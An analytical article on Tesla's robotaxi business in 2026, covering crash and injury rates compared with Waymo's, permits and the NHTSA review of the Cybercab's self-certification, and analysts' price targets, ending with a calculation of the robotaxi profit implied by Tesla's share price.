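Tesla's driverless mileage roughly doubled from August to September, while crashes fell by a third. If the underlying crash rate had been the same in both months, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. Later filings could still add crashes to September's count. Motorhead's conclusion that crashes were rising faster than mileage may be true of August, but the September figures so far contradict it.

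A similar calculation for Waymo gives about one filing every 120,000 miles, assuming that nearly all of the 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports were Waymo's and that Waymo had driven about 320 million driverless miles by the end of September. Some of those crashes happened during tests with a person at the wheel, so the rate for Waymo's driverless cars was probably lower. Tesla's record looks worse than Waymo's, but not dramatically worse.

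The Cybercab had eight reported crashes by mid-November. According to Loynds, four involved driverless Cybercabs in Austin. The other four involved human-supervised test versions with steering wheels and brake pedals in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. Most of the crashes happened at low speed. In one, the car crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at 3 miles an hour.

### How many miles are enough?

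Crash counts include minor scrapes as well as serious injuries, so injuries are a better measure of safety. But injuries are rarer, and a small fleet can go a long time without one by luck. In July, Elluswamy said that there had been "zero notable incidents" in Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles. By then Tesla had probably had about eight of the driverless crashes that Motorhead counted, so he must not have considered most reportable crashes notable.

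Even if none of those crashes hurt anyone, the record proved very little. Tesla's first weekly safety report, in October, estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the 3.1 million miles it covered, or one every 344,000 miles, according to DoNews. At that rate an average driver would have had about 1.1 injury crashes in 380,000 miles. If crashes happen independently, the chance of having none when the expected number is 1.1 is

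e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%.

So a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same clean record.

By October the evidence was much stronger. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.1 million miles. When nine injury crashes are expected, the chance of having none is e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000.

NHTSA's files cast some doubt on the zero in Tesla's safety report. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near roadworks, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care. Tesla's report to NHTSA recorded a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may have left the crash out of its safety report because it doesn't count hitting a pothole as a collision,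 or because its only evidence of the injury was the customer's account. Loynds also lists a crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital.

If both crashes count, Tesla had two injury crashes where human drivers would have had nine. Cars only as safe as the average driver would have had about a 0.6% chance of two or fewer, so Tesla's driverless cars were still probably better than the average driver at avoiding injury crashes.

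Waymo has far more data. It says that up to December 2025, its cars had 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. They also had 83% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 92% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. In September 2026 Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo does these studies itself, but it publishes the data and the method.

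The table turns the injury figures into rates. Waymo's numbers of crashes are worked out from its percentages.

| | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, by Waymo's estimate | 170.7 million | About 660 | 3.9 |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | 170.7 million | About 120 | 0.7 |
| Human drivers, by Tesla's estimate | 3.1 million | 9 | 2.9 |
| Tesla, to 18 October 2026 | 3.1 million | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.6 |

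Tesla's injury-crash rate looks as good as Waymo's, but Tesla has driven too few miles to establish that. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. Zero, one or two crashes would therefore be unsurprising, even if Tesla's true rate were 50% higher than Waymo's.

Serious injuries take even longer to measure. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers are in one serious crash about every 4.5 million miles. A company with no serious crashes needs to drive about three times that distance, or 13.5 million miles, to be 95% confident of beating that rate. Tesla had driven less than a thirtieth of that in July. If all of the 10 million miles it announced on 2 December were driverless, it could reach 13.5 million around the end of the year.

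Regulators in Texas and Florida did not wait for this evidence, so safety concerns limited the fleet in July mainly because Tesla itself was cautious. Tesla now has a better case for expanding, but also more chances of a serious crash that could weaken that case. At 1.5 million miles a week, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a serious crash about every three weeks. At Waymo's rate, it would still have about one a year.

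### State permits

Texas hardly limits the growth of Tesla's driverless fleet. The state let Tesla register 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving Day alone. Tesla's service there was small in July because the company chose to run few cars.

Nevada regulators also approved robotaxi permits in Las Vegas for Tesla, Uber and Waymo on 20 August 2026, according to *Tesla Rallies 4% on Europe Semi Launch and Las Vegas Robotaxi Permits* (Moadel, 2026). The approval reportedly allows up to 5,000 vehicles, almost four times Tesla's total number of robotaxis in December. Tesla still had no service in Las Vegas in mid-October, so it evidently needed more than the permit to launch there.

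Investors seemed to value the approval more for Tesla than for Uber or Waymo's parent, Alphabet. The next morning Tesla's shares were up 4%, Uber's 2% and Alphabet's 0.3%. Tesla had also announced a European launch event for its electric truck, which may explain part of the difference.

Regulation limits Tesla most in California. In July, Waymo and Zoox could offer paid driverless rides there and Tesla couldn't, and that hadn't changed by late November. California grants permission in stages, from testing with a driver to charging passengers for driverless rides, and Tesla can't skip stages by building more cars. The state is also a very large market. Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for about three-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles in the spring of 2026.

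### The Cybercab's certification

The federal government sets safety standards for cars but doesn't approve each model before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Some standards assume that a car has controls for a human driver. Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls don't apply to the Cybercab (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*).

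Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, petitioned NHTSA for an exemption from the standards and got approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Federal law has long limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each carmaker, and Tesla has the capacity to build about 50 times that many Cybercabs. Tesla avoided the wait and the cap by certifying the car itself, but it took the risk that NHTSA would disagree after hundreds of cars were already on the road.

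NHTSA opened its review on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service. It is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA estimated in the notice that the review covered 1,000 vehicles, but Tesla had registered more than that in Texas by the end of November.

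The agency sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered, but according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good Tesla's legal argument is.

NHTSA seems sympathetic to cars of this kind. In the past year it has begun work on eight rule changes, covering brake pedals, mirrors, windscreen wipers and lighting among other things. But the existing standards stay in force until that work is finished, and the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it had to make sure companies follow the law, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported. A permanent ban therefore looks unlikely, but an order to stop using the cars until the rules change is possible.

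Such an order would do a lot of damage, because Cybercabs made up about 60% of Tesla's registered fleet in Texas by late November. They have no steering wheel, and a software update can't add one. Tesla could put more Model Ys into service, or build Cybercabs with controls like those in its test cars, but it would lose months of growth. In July Tesla did not yet face this risk, because the Cybercab was carrying only employees.

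### Building the cars

Production wasn't limiting the fleet's growth in July. Tesla delivered more than 5,000 vehicles a day in the second quarter, so the 175 robotaxis on the Texas register in mid-July equaled less than an hour's deliveries. The company could have added thousands of Model Ys to the fleet if it had trusted them to drive alone.

The Cybercab is a new car from a new production line, and Texas had only 45 on its register at the start of September. On the October earnings call, Lars Moravy said that all the Cybercabs Tesla was making in Texas were going to its own robotaxi fleet, though he hoped to deliver some to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that buyers couldn't use the car until Tesla releases unsupervised FSD to customers. Musk said that most Cybercabs would belong to Tesla, so early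 sales are unlikely to take many cars from the fleet.

Tesla registered 534 Cybercabs in Texas in November, or about 130 a week. It has the capacity to make more than 125,000 a year, or about 2,400 a week, so registrations were about a twentieth of capacity. New production lines often run far below capacity in their first year, and this may be the whole explanation. Tesla may also be building Cybercabs faster than it can put them to work. The video of more than 50 parked in Dallas before service began there fits that possibility, but 50 cars are less than half a week's registrations.

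If production stayed at 130 a week, Tesla would build about 6,800 Cybercabs a year. At full capacity it would build 125,000 a year. If each lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 625,000, because every new car would replace a worn-out one. To reach a million robotaxis, Tesla would need a larger factory, longer-lasting cars, or customers' cars in the fleet.

Battery supply is unlikely to limit the fleet's growth. Building 125,000 Cybercabs a year would take about 6 gigawatt-hours of batteries, assuming 50 kilowatt-hours per car. Tesla's other cars would use about 144 gigawatt-hours a year, assuming 75 kilowatt-hours per car and deliveries at the second quarter's rate.

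### Charging, cleaning and depots

A robotaxi needs people and places to look after it, and Tesla has to provide them in every city it enters. The figures below are only rough assumptions. If a robotaxi drives 1,150 miles a week, the distance estimated for a Waymo, and gets four miles from a kilowatt-hour, it needs about 41 kilowatt-hours a day. A charger that delivers 100 kilowatts could provide this in 25 minutes. If each charger served 30 cars a day, and each car needed 15 minutes of cleaning and inspection, Tesla would need:

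| Robotaxis | Chargers | Eight-hour cleaning shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 43 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 333 | 313 |
| 125,000 | 4,167 | 3,906 |

Tesla already runs a large charging network, so it could easily manage the first row of the table. It could afford even the last, since it spent $5.79 billion on capital projects in one quarter. The main difficulty is that depots take much longer to build than cars. They have to be close to passengers, or the cars waste miles driving back and forth, and a large charging site can wait a year or more for a grid connection.

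Depots probably didn't limit the fleet's size in July, when a few dozen driverless cars could share existing buildings and chargers. They may limit it now outside Austin. On 2 December the Cybercab was still running only in Austin and Dallas, although Tesla had been building it for months and had driverless Model Ys in four other cities. Tesla planned to bring the Cybercab to Miami on 10 December, according to Kothari.

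## What did JPMorgan and other analysts say Tesla was worth?

JPMorgan's price target for Tesla was $115 in July 2025 and $475 in June 2026. Between those dates, the bank assigned the stock to a new analyst, who valued Tesla mainly for businesses it has yet to build. JPMorgan had praised the Austin service while its target was $115. The bank has since cut its target from $475 to $430. After Tesla's poor second-quarter results in July 2026, analysts' targets ranged from $130 to $600.

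### A "solid" ride and a $115 target

Within a month of the Austin launch, JPMorgan analysts rode in a Tesla robotaxi and found it "solid" and consistently safe, according to GuruFocus' *Tesla Draws Optimism From JPMorgan on Robotaxi Debut*. The bank still thought the shares were worth about 65% less than their price. It had repeated its $115 target on 7 July 2025, arguing that Tesla's valuation made no sense compared with those of the other "Magnificent Seven" large American technology companies.

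GuruFocus called JPMorgan's rating of Tesla "sell", but the bank's own term was "underweight". Underweight is the lowest of JPMorgan's three ratings and advises clients to own less of a stock than they otherwise would. MarketBeat's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Cuts Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Price Target to $115.00* recorded the rating in April 2025, when the bank lowered its target from $120.

Ryan Brinkman, one of Wall Street's best-known Tesla sceptics, had covered the company for JPMorgan since 2015 and was mostly worried about car sales. In early July 2025 he expected Tesla to deliver 360,000 cars in the second quarter, below the average forecast of 392,000. He also cut his forecast of 2025 profit from $2.07 a share to $1.75, according to GuruFocus' *TSLA*. His price target was still 66 times that profit, while large carmakers often trade at around ten times theirs, so even he valued Tesla as more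 than an ordinary car company.

By January 2026, Brinkman's price target was $145. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) down 20% in 2026* (2026) reports that he repeated it in April, after Tesla built 50,363 more cars in a quarter than it delivered, its largest gap on record. Musk replied "lol" on X. In his last comments on the company, Brinkman questioned its appetite for capital spending and warned of legal trouble over the millions of older cars that Musk had admitted lack the hardware to drive themselves.

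### The $475 target

Rajat Gupta, who had worked on Brinkman's team, took over in early May 2026. On 5 June he raised the rating to neutral and the target to $475. Tesla had closed at $418.45 the day before, so he expected a gain of about 13%, which he did not think was enough to recommend buying.

The $330 increase in the target was worth about $1.07 trillion across Tesla's 3,237 million shares. It came from a change in method, not from anything Tesla did between April and June. When Gupta published, about 20 driverless cars were serving the whole Austin area. Brinkman had valued Tesla as a carmaker, as Miami Herald's *JPMorgan significantly raises Tesla stock price target* explained, while Gupta valued it as a "physical AI" company, one that puts AI into machines such as cars and robots. He modeled Tesla's robotaxi fleet to 2040, according to Sherwood News' *Longtime Tesla bear JPMorgan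 upgraded Tesla and raised its price target*.

Claims Journal's *JP Morgan Upgrades Tesla to 'Neutral', Sees Robotics Driving Long-Term Growth* (2026) reports that Gupta expected revenue to grow from about $95 billion in 2025 to roughly $203 billion in 2030, with nearly half the increase coming from services and newer businesses. Gupta also expected adjusted profit to rise from about $1.95 a share in 2026 to about $7.50 in 2030.

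A profit of $7.50 a share on 3.54 billion shares is about $26.6 billion, or 13% of the forecast revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's adjusted profit was about 6% of revenue. Gupta was therefore forecasting that Tesla would double both its sales and its profit margin. *JPMorgan Lifts Tesla to $475 on AI Pivot* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that he didn't expect free cash flow to turn positive until 2029.

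Much of Gupta's case for $475 was unrelated to taxis. His central argument was that Tesla makes so much of its own technology, including batteries, chips, software and the cars themselves. He called this integration "unmatched at an industrial level scale" and thought investors still underrated the head start it gives Tesla. He compared Tesla to Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva for its own use and turned its computing expertise into a business serving other companies. Tesla could likewise use Optimus robots in its own factories, cut its costs by about 5%, and sell the robots once they were proven.

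Gupta also estimated that by 2035 customers could be spending $3.9 trillion, presumably each year, across five markets (cars, energy storage, robotaxis, humanoid robots and infrastructure licensing). This figure covers spending with all suppliers, so it is not a valuation of Tesla, although Sherwood News called it a "$3.9 trillion valuation model". The revenue Gupta forecast for Tesla in 2030 is about 5% of that total.

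Gupta warned that the risks were high because Tesla had to win regulators' approval, prove its cars safe in large numbers and make immature technologies work (Quartz, 2026). He also conceded that the stock's multiples were "undeniably lofty on near-term earnings".

The timing of the upgrade attracted suspicion. The day before, JPMorgan had held a SpaceX event at its New York headquarters, where its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, interviewed Musk by video link in front of nearly 3,500 clients and called him a modern Edison. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and banks earn fees from such sales. 财联社 remarked in *摩根大通更换覆盖特斯拉的分析师，新人起手将目标价翻了3倍* (2026) that it was hard not to connect the event with the upgrade. The timing is a fair reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that anyone pressured Gupta. He had been covering Tesla for a month, new analysts often start with a new model,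 and he didn't advise clients to buy the stock.

### JPMorgan from July to November 2026

JPMorgan kept its $475 price target for Tesla on 2 July 2026, after strong delivery figures, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026). It kept the target again on 7 July, in a comment about combining Tesla's operations with SpaceX's. After the quarterly results it cut the target to $445, dpa-AFX reported on 23 July. 金融界's *小摩：下调特斯拉目标价至450美元，短期震荡无损长期潜力* (2026) gave the new target as $450, but Electrek also put it at around $445 in August, so $445 is probably right.

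JPMorgan blamed the poor profit on lower income from regulatory credits (which Tesla sells to other carmakers), subsidised loans for car buyers, battery warranty costs and more expensive raw materials. It was much more positive about robotaxis, and considered the most important message of the results to be that driverless mileage had grown 10% a week since January with a good safety record. The bank also accepted Tesla's explanation that it was prioritising miles driven over the number of vehicles.

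Tesla's mileage was growing impressively fast but was still tiny. If weekly mileage had grown by 10% each week for 26 weeks, for a total of 380,000 miles by 22 July, Tesla would have driven about 38,000 miles in the last week. Waymo averaged about a hundred times as many miles a week that spring.

In August JPMorgan met Tesla's managers at the company's factory in Fremont, California. The managers said they were holding back further Model Y robotaxis because they were confident of scaling up the Cybercab, and that they expected the fleet to grow faster from late 2026. They were aiming for a long-run cost of about $0.30 a mile. Electrek complained in *Tesla says FSD v15 is a ‘step-change,’ Optimus sells in 2027* that JPMorgan's Gupta had relayed these claims without much pushback, and that "confidence in scaling" is different from a service that has scaled.

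Electrek was right about the evidence available in August, but Tesla's managers turned out to be right about the Cybercab, which entered service two weeks later. Tesla had registered 1,107 of them in Texas by the end of November. The managers' statement about the Model Y looks less accurate, because the number registered in the state rose from about 269 on 1 September to 734 in mid-November.

Gupta published his most detailed robotaxi forecast in early September. *The Tesla Network Is Dead* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he expected about $320 billion of robotaxi revenue by 2035, with about $314 billion coming from cars that Tesla owns and runs. Only about $5 billion would come from customers' cars, so almost nothing would remain of the plan that Musk compares to Airbnb. Tesla would keep nearly all of the fares but would also have to pay for nearly all of the cars.

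Under the June forecasts, most of the growth to $320 billion would also have to come after 2030. Tesla's total revenue was expected to grow by $108 billion between 2025 and 2030, with about half of that coming from all the newer businesses together. Robotaxis could therefore bring in at most about $54 billion in 2030, and would have to grow about sixfold in the following five years to reach $320 billion.

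On 16 November the bank's target was $430 and its rating was still neutral, according to dpa-AFX. The target is 17% above the close on 7 December.

### How analysts reach a target

Analysts who think a company's businesses have little in common often value each one separately and add up the results, a method called sum of the parts. Morgan Stanley published a full example for Tesla in January 2026. *Exit Model X/S, Enter Robots*, by Percoco, Haigian and colleagues, set a price target of $415. It also included a bear case, in which much goes wrong for Tesla, and a bull case, in which nearly everything goes right.

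| Value per share | Bear case | Target | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $23 | $45 | $80 |
| Energy | $19 | $40 | $80 |
| Robotaxis | $43 | $125 | $206 |
| Network services | $50 | $145 | $254 |
| Humanoid robots | $0 | $60 | $225 |
| Total | $135 | $415 | $845 |
| Robotaxis in 2040 | 2 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |

Network services are mainly subscriptions, including FSD. The car business, which brings in most of Tesla's revenue today, makes up only 11% of the target. Robotaxis, network services and humanoid robots account for 83% of the gap between the bank's bear and bull cases.

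To value one of the parts, an analyst can forecast the cash it will produce each year and discount each amount for the wait:

value today = cash in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + cash in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. Morgan Stanley used an r of 10.9% for the car business. The bank also valued the robotaxi business by discounting future cash flows, assuming a fleet of about 5 million cars by 2040 and fares of about $1.33 a mile.

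Piper Sandler, another investment bank, valued Tesla by discounting the cash it forecast from 17 product lines, excluding Optimus. Its analyst, Potter, concluded that Tesla without Optimus was worth about $400 a share, and wrote that at this price "investors can buy Optimus for free". Sceptics replied that his $400 relied on a multiple of 233 times the profit expected for 2027, according to the investment site TIKR. The high multiple doesn't prove him wrong, since a discounted forecast can put most of the cash after 2027, but it means $400 is no more reliable as a minimum value than the forecast behind it.

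A quicker method is to multiply a future year's profit by a suitable number. Morgan Stanley's $415 is 50 times the EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) it expects in 2030. JPMorgan's $475 was 63 times Gupta's profit forecast for the same year, which was about $7.50 a share. If Tesla meets that forecast and investors by then pay 30 times profit, still a generous multiple for a large company, the shares would be worth $225. Anyone who had bought them the day before Gupta's upgrade would have lost almost half their money. His target makes sense only if profits keep growing very fast after 2030.

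### How much of a target is robotaxis

Robotaxis made up $125, or 30%, of Morgan Stanley's $415 price target. The bank assumed about 3.545 billion shares, so it valued the robotaxi business at about $443 billion. When it raised the target to $417 in July 2026, it kept the robotaxi part at $125, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Car delivery is the foundation, and physical AI is the engine*.

More than 30% of Morgan Stanley's price target depends on self-driving software. In its model, 80% of the relevant owners pay $240 a month for network services by 2040. They are unlikely to pay that much for software they have to supervise. Robotaxis and network services together make up 65% of the target, though some of the value of network services comes from charging and other services that Tesla could still sell if FSD did not improve.

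A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had a target of $430 a share and attributed only $90 (21%) to robotaxis. GuruFocus' *Tesla Shares Rises as Morgan Stanley Upgraded Price Target to $430* reported that the bank then expected 7.5 million cars by 2040, earning $1.46 a mile. By January 2026 the bank had a new lead analyst on Tesla and expected a third fewer cars and lower fares, yet it valued the robotaxi business 39% higher. Being a year closer to the expected profits would raise the value by only about 10%. The rest of the increase must have come from other assumptions, such as higher margins or earlier growth.

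Others think robotaxis matter far more. ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's investment firm, expects them to provide nearly 90% of Tesla's value and earnings by 2029. Emmanuel Rosner of Wolfe Research forecasts robotaxi revenue of $250 billion by 2035, which could support a value of $2.75 trillion, according to Star-Telegram's *Tesla stock gets new SpaceX boost in Wall Street bull case*. If Rosner means a value in 2035, an investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay at most about $1.17 trillion for it in 2026, almost exactly Tesla's total market value on 7 December.

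Estimates of the total market vary even more. Tom Narayan of RBC Capital uses $4.2 trillion for robotaxis alone, more than Gupta's $3.9 trillion for robotaxis and four other markets combined. Liyanage reported that JPMorgan thought Tesla's robotaxi fleet could reach 40 million cars by 2040. That is eight times Morgan Stanley's number, and may be a mistake or a figure for the whole industry.

### The range of targets

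The table compares each firm's latest published figure with Tesla's close of $368.12 on 7 December 2026. Several of the figures are from July and may be out of date. The November figures for UBS and Jefferies come from two dpa-AFX reports, *UBS stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026) and *JEFFERIES stuft Tesla auf 'Hold'* (2026). *Tesla Crashed 14%. Wall Street's Targets Now Span $130 to $600* (Javed, 2026) gives the lowest figure, and *Deutsche Bank Slashes Tesla Stock Price Target Over Lagging Robotaxi Progress* (Raghunath, 2026) gives Deutsche Bank's.

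| Firm | Rating | Figure | Date in 2026 | Compared with $368.12 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | Outperform | $600 | July | +63% | Star-Telegram |
| RBC Capital | Buy | $500 | July | +36% | Star-Telegram |
| Bank of America | Buy | $460 | July | +25% | Star-Telegram |
| JPMorgan | Neutral | $430 | 16 November | +17% | dpa-AFX |
| UBS | Neutral | $425 | 19 November | +15% | dpa-AFX |
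| Deutsche Bank | Buy | $420 | 27 July | +14% | Raghunath |
| Morgan Stanley | Equal-weight | $417 | Mid-July | +13% | Zhitongcaijing |
| Goldman Sachs | Neutral | $375 | July | +2% | Star-Telegram |
| Jefferies | Hold | $375 | 10 November | +2% | dpa-AFX |
| Morningstar | Overvalued | $300 | January | −19% | Morningstar |
| Lowest target after the July results | Not given | $130 | 24 July | −65% | Javed |

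Two of the highest targets call for caution. Dan Ives, who set Wedbush's $600 target, has since left the firm. Narayan raised RBC's target from $475 to $500 because of talk that SpaceX might buy Tesla at a premium, and those talks have ended.

Morningstar's $300 is a fair value, an estimate of what a share is worth now, whereas a price target is a forecast of its future price. In January, Morningstar forecast in *Tesla* (2026) that the service would remain in testing throughout 2026 and launch fully in 2027 or 2028. Tesla has since moved faster than "testing" suggests, and by mid-October it was carrying paying passengers in six cities with no employee in the car.

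The average target has changed little. It was about $411 in January, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Price Target Cut to $145.00 by Analysts at JPMorgan Chase*, $403 in June and $401 in late July, by which time the stock had fallen to $309. Individual analysts disagreed widely, with January targets in Morgan Stanley's survey ranging from $25.28 to $600. In June, 24 analysts rated the stock a buy, 23 a hold and seven a sell.

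Banks that publish price targets for Tesla may also want its business. Morgan Stanley disclosed in January that it owned at least 1% of Tesla's shares, had Tesla as an investment-banking client and expected or hoped to earn banking fees from it within three months. One member of the research team owned the stock. Despite these conflicts of interest, the team set its target 4% below the share price at the time.

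### What the optimists and sceptics disagree about

Narayan argues that Tesla doesn't have to dominate the robotaxi market. If that market reaches $4.2 trillion, a 5% share would bring in $210 billion a year, more than twice Tesla's total revenue in 2025. Ives says Tesla already has millions of cars on the road that could run profitable software. He thinks investors still underestimate how far FSD, robotaxis and Optimus can change what kind of company Tesla is.

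The best sceptical argument is that Tesla's robotaxis will work but will face several competitors. Gary Black of the investment firm The Future Fund said in August that most Wall Street analysts expect several companies to achieve driverless operation at about the same time as Tesla. The technology would then "quickly become a commodity", and Tesla would get a modest share of the market, as Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026) reported. Black compared the most optimistic robotaxi forecasts to small investors' earlier belief that Tesla would sell 20 million electric cars a year by 2030.

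Competition would hurt profits much more than revenue. In Morgan Stanley's January 2025 model, Tesla collects $1.46 a mile with an EBITDA margin of 29%, which implies costs of about $1.04 a mile before the cost of the cars. If rivals forced fares down by 20%, EBITDA would fall from 42 cents a mile to 13 cents, a drop of about 70%.

If Tesla's target of $0.30 a mile covers the same expenses and Tesla can reach it, the company could charge less than its rivals spend and still make money. Tesla's cheap cameras and two-seat car make lower costs plausible, but $0.30 is less than a third of what Morgan Stanley assumed.

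In January, Tesla said it had well over 500 cars carrying paying customers in Austin and the Bay Area. Percoco and colleagues were pleasantly surprised, because they had guessed about 200. But most of those must have been Bay Area cars with human drivers, since volunteers had found only 34 in Austin the month before. The team said the numbers to watch were the size of the driverless fleet and its safety record once the monitors had gone.

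Edison Yu of Deutsche Bank was disappointed by the same service in July. He still recommended the stock, but cut his target from $465 to $420 because robotaxis and Optimus were growing more slowly than Wall Street had expected. He also warned that Tesla might go the rest of the year without a major milestone, but Tesla launched the Cybercab five weeks later.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts of the fleet have been much more accurate than Musk's. In December 2025 it expected 1,000 Tesla robotaxis in 2026, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati, and by July it expected about 1,500 by the end of the year, including cars with human supervision. It forecast only 30,000 for 2030. The fleet would then have to grow by about 67% a year for ten years to reach 5 million in 2040, so nearly all of the $125 a share depends on growth after 2030.

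This may be why the fleet's rapid growth in the autumn had so little effect on analysts' price targets. Between mid-July and 16 November, Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 175 cars to about 1,300, while JPMorgan cut its target from $475 to $430. An analyst who had already assumed 1,500 robotaxis by December had no reason to raise a target when most of them were registered.

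## How large a robotaxi business would justify the share price?

Tesla's robotaxis would need to earn roughly $78 billion a year after tax by the end of 2033 to justify the company's closing share price of $368.12 on 7 December 2026. That is about 24 times what the whole company earned in its last four reported quarters. Earning that much would take about 5 million robotaxis at the profit per car estimated below, and Tesla had about 1,300. These figures assume that success is certain and that robotaxis account for all the value investors see beyond Tesla's existing businesses. If the chance of success is 50%, the required profit and fleet size double.

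Analysts usually forecast the fleet and derive a share price from it. Working back from the price to the fleet shows what a buyer at that price has to believe, though it doesn't predict anything.

### What Tesla earns now

In the four quarters to September 2026, Tesla made a net profit of $3.2 billion on revenue of $103.6 billion. Even that profit overstates how well its main businesses did. In the second quarter, Tesla earned $398 million from operations, less than the $422 million it received in interest on its cash. Net profit that quarter also included an unrealised gain of $1.0 billion on Tesla's stake in SpaceX (Juurikas, *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings deck recap*, 2026). In the third quarter, Tesla's operating profit was $718 million, or 2.6% of revenue (Xinhua, *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct*, 2026).

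Free cash flow over the same four quarters was $3.3 billion. The latest quarter contributed $1.53 billion, partly because Tesla's capital spending was $4.73 billion, below the roughly $7.5 billion analysts had forecast. If Tesla had spent the forecast amount, that quarter's free cash flow would have been about minus $1.2 billion.

Tesla's *Q1 2026 Earnings Consensus* (2026), a company-compiled average of analysts' forecasts, put net profit for 2026 at about $4.0 billion, but Tesla had made only $2.4 billion by the end of September.

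Tesla doesn't disclose its robotaxi revenue, but its mileage can be used to estimate it roughly. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by the July results call, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). At $1.33 a mile, the fare in Morgan Stanley's long-run forecast, those miles would have brought in about $3.3 million since the launch, which is what Tesla's other businesses take in about every 17 minutes.

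Robotaxi revenue rose with the autumn's growth but is still very small. If Tesla was driving 1.5 million miles a week by late November and carried a paying passenger on five-eighths of them, the same fare would bring in about $65 million a year. In an investment memo from May, Chua (2026) reported second-hand that Musk had said robotaxi revenue would not be material in 2026, and the mileage supports this.

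### What the rest of Tesla is worth

Robotaxis don't need to justify the part of Tesla's value that comes from its cars and batteries. Estimates of that part vary widely. Jed Dorsheimer of the investment bank William Blair valued the car business at only $30 a share, according to Reportify's *Tesla's car business is only worth $30 a share, analyst warns*. That is about $106 billion and doesn't include energy storage. At the high end, Dolphin Research (2026) attributed 40% of a $1.3 trillion valuation, or about $524 billion, to hardware such as cars and energy storage. Morgan Stanley's estimates of $45 a share for cars and $40 for energy total about $300 billion.

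Morgan Stanley values Tesla's energy storage business nearly as highly as its car business because storage is more profitable for its size. In the year to June 2026, storage brought in 12% of Tesla's revenue and 19% of its gross profit, according to figures in Tesla's second-quarter update. But its gross margin fell to 20% in the second quarter, and Lambert reported that Tesla installed 13.7 gigawatt-hours of storage in the third quarter, when analysts had expected about 15.9.

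A rough check suggests that $300 billion is generous. Tesla spent about $8.9 billion on research and development in the four quarters to September. If half of that went to robotaxis, robots and chips, dropping those projects would have raised operating profit to about $7.9 billion, or $5.9 billion after tax at 25%. At 25 times profit, the existing businesses would be worth $148 billion, and Tesla's $45 billion of cash and short-term investments would bring the total to about $190 billion. Toyota and the Chinese carmaker BYD trade at only five to ten times their profits, according to Chua. A high estimate for the existing businesses leaves less of the share price for robotaxis to justify, so using $300 billion favors Tesla.

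### From the price to a profit

The yearly profit that robotaxis have to earn is

E = s × (V − B) × (1 + r)ᵀ ÷ (p × M),

where

- E is the yearly robotaxi profit, after tax, in year T;
- V is Tesla's market value;
- B is the value of its existing businesses;
- s is the share of the remaining value that comes from robotaxis instead of robots or other new products;
- r is the yearly return that investors require;
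- T is the number of years until the business is mature;
- p is the chance that it succeeds, with a value of nothing if it fails; and
- M is the price-earnings ratio of the mature business.

Investors pay V − B today for businesses that hardly exist yet, of which s(V − B) is for robotaxis. Multiplying the robotaxi amount by (1 + r)ᵀ and dividing by p gives what the robotaxi business has to be worth in year T if it succeeds. Dividing that value by M gives the corresponding yearly profit.

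The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. At the close on 7 December, Tesla's 3,540 million shares, including those it may have to issue later, were worth $1.3 trillion. Those later shares belong in the count because their owners will have a claim on the same robotaxi profits. Take V = $1.3 trillion, B = $0.3 trillion, s = 1, r = 10%, T = 7, p = 1 and M = 25. Then

E = $1 trillion × 1.1⁷ ÷ 25 ≈ $78 billion a year.

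If each robotaxi made a profit of $30,000 a year, Tesla would need 2.6 million of them, or 5.2 million with p = 0.5. Tesla estimated in 2019 that a robotaxi could make the same amount, but it did not have to earn that much against competitors.

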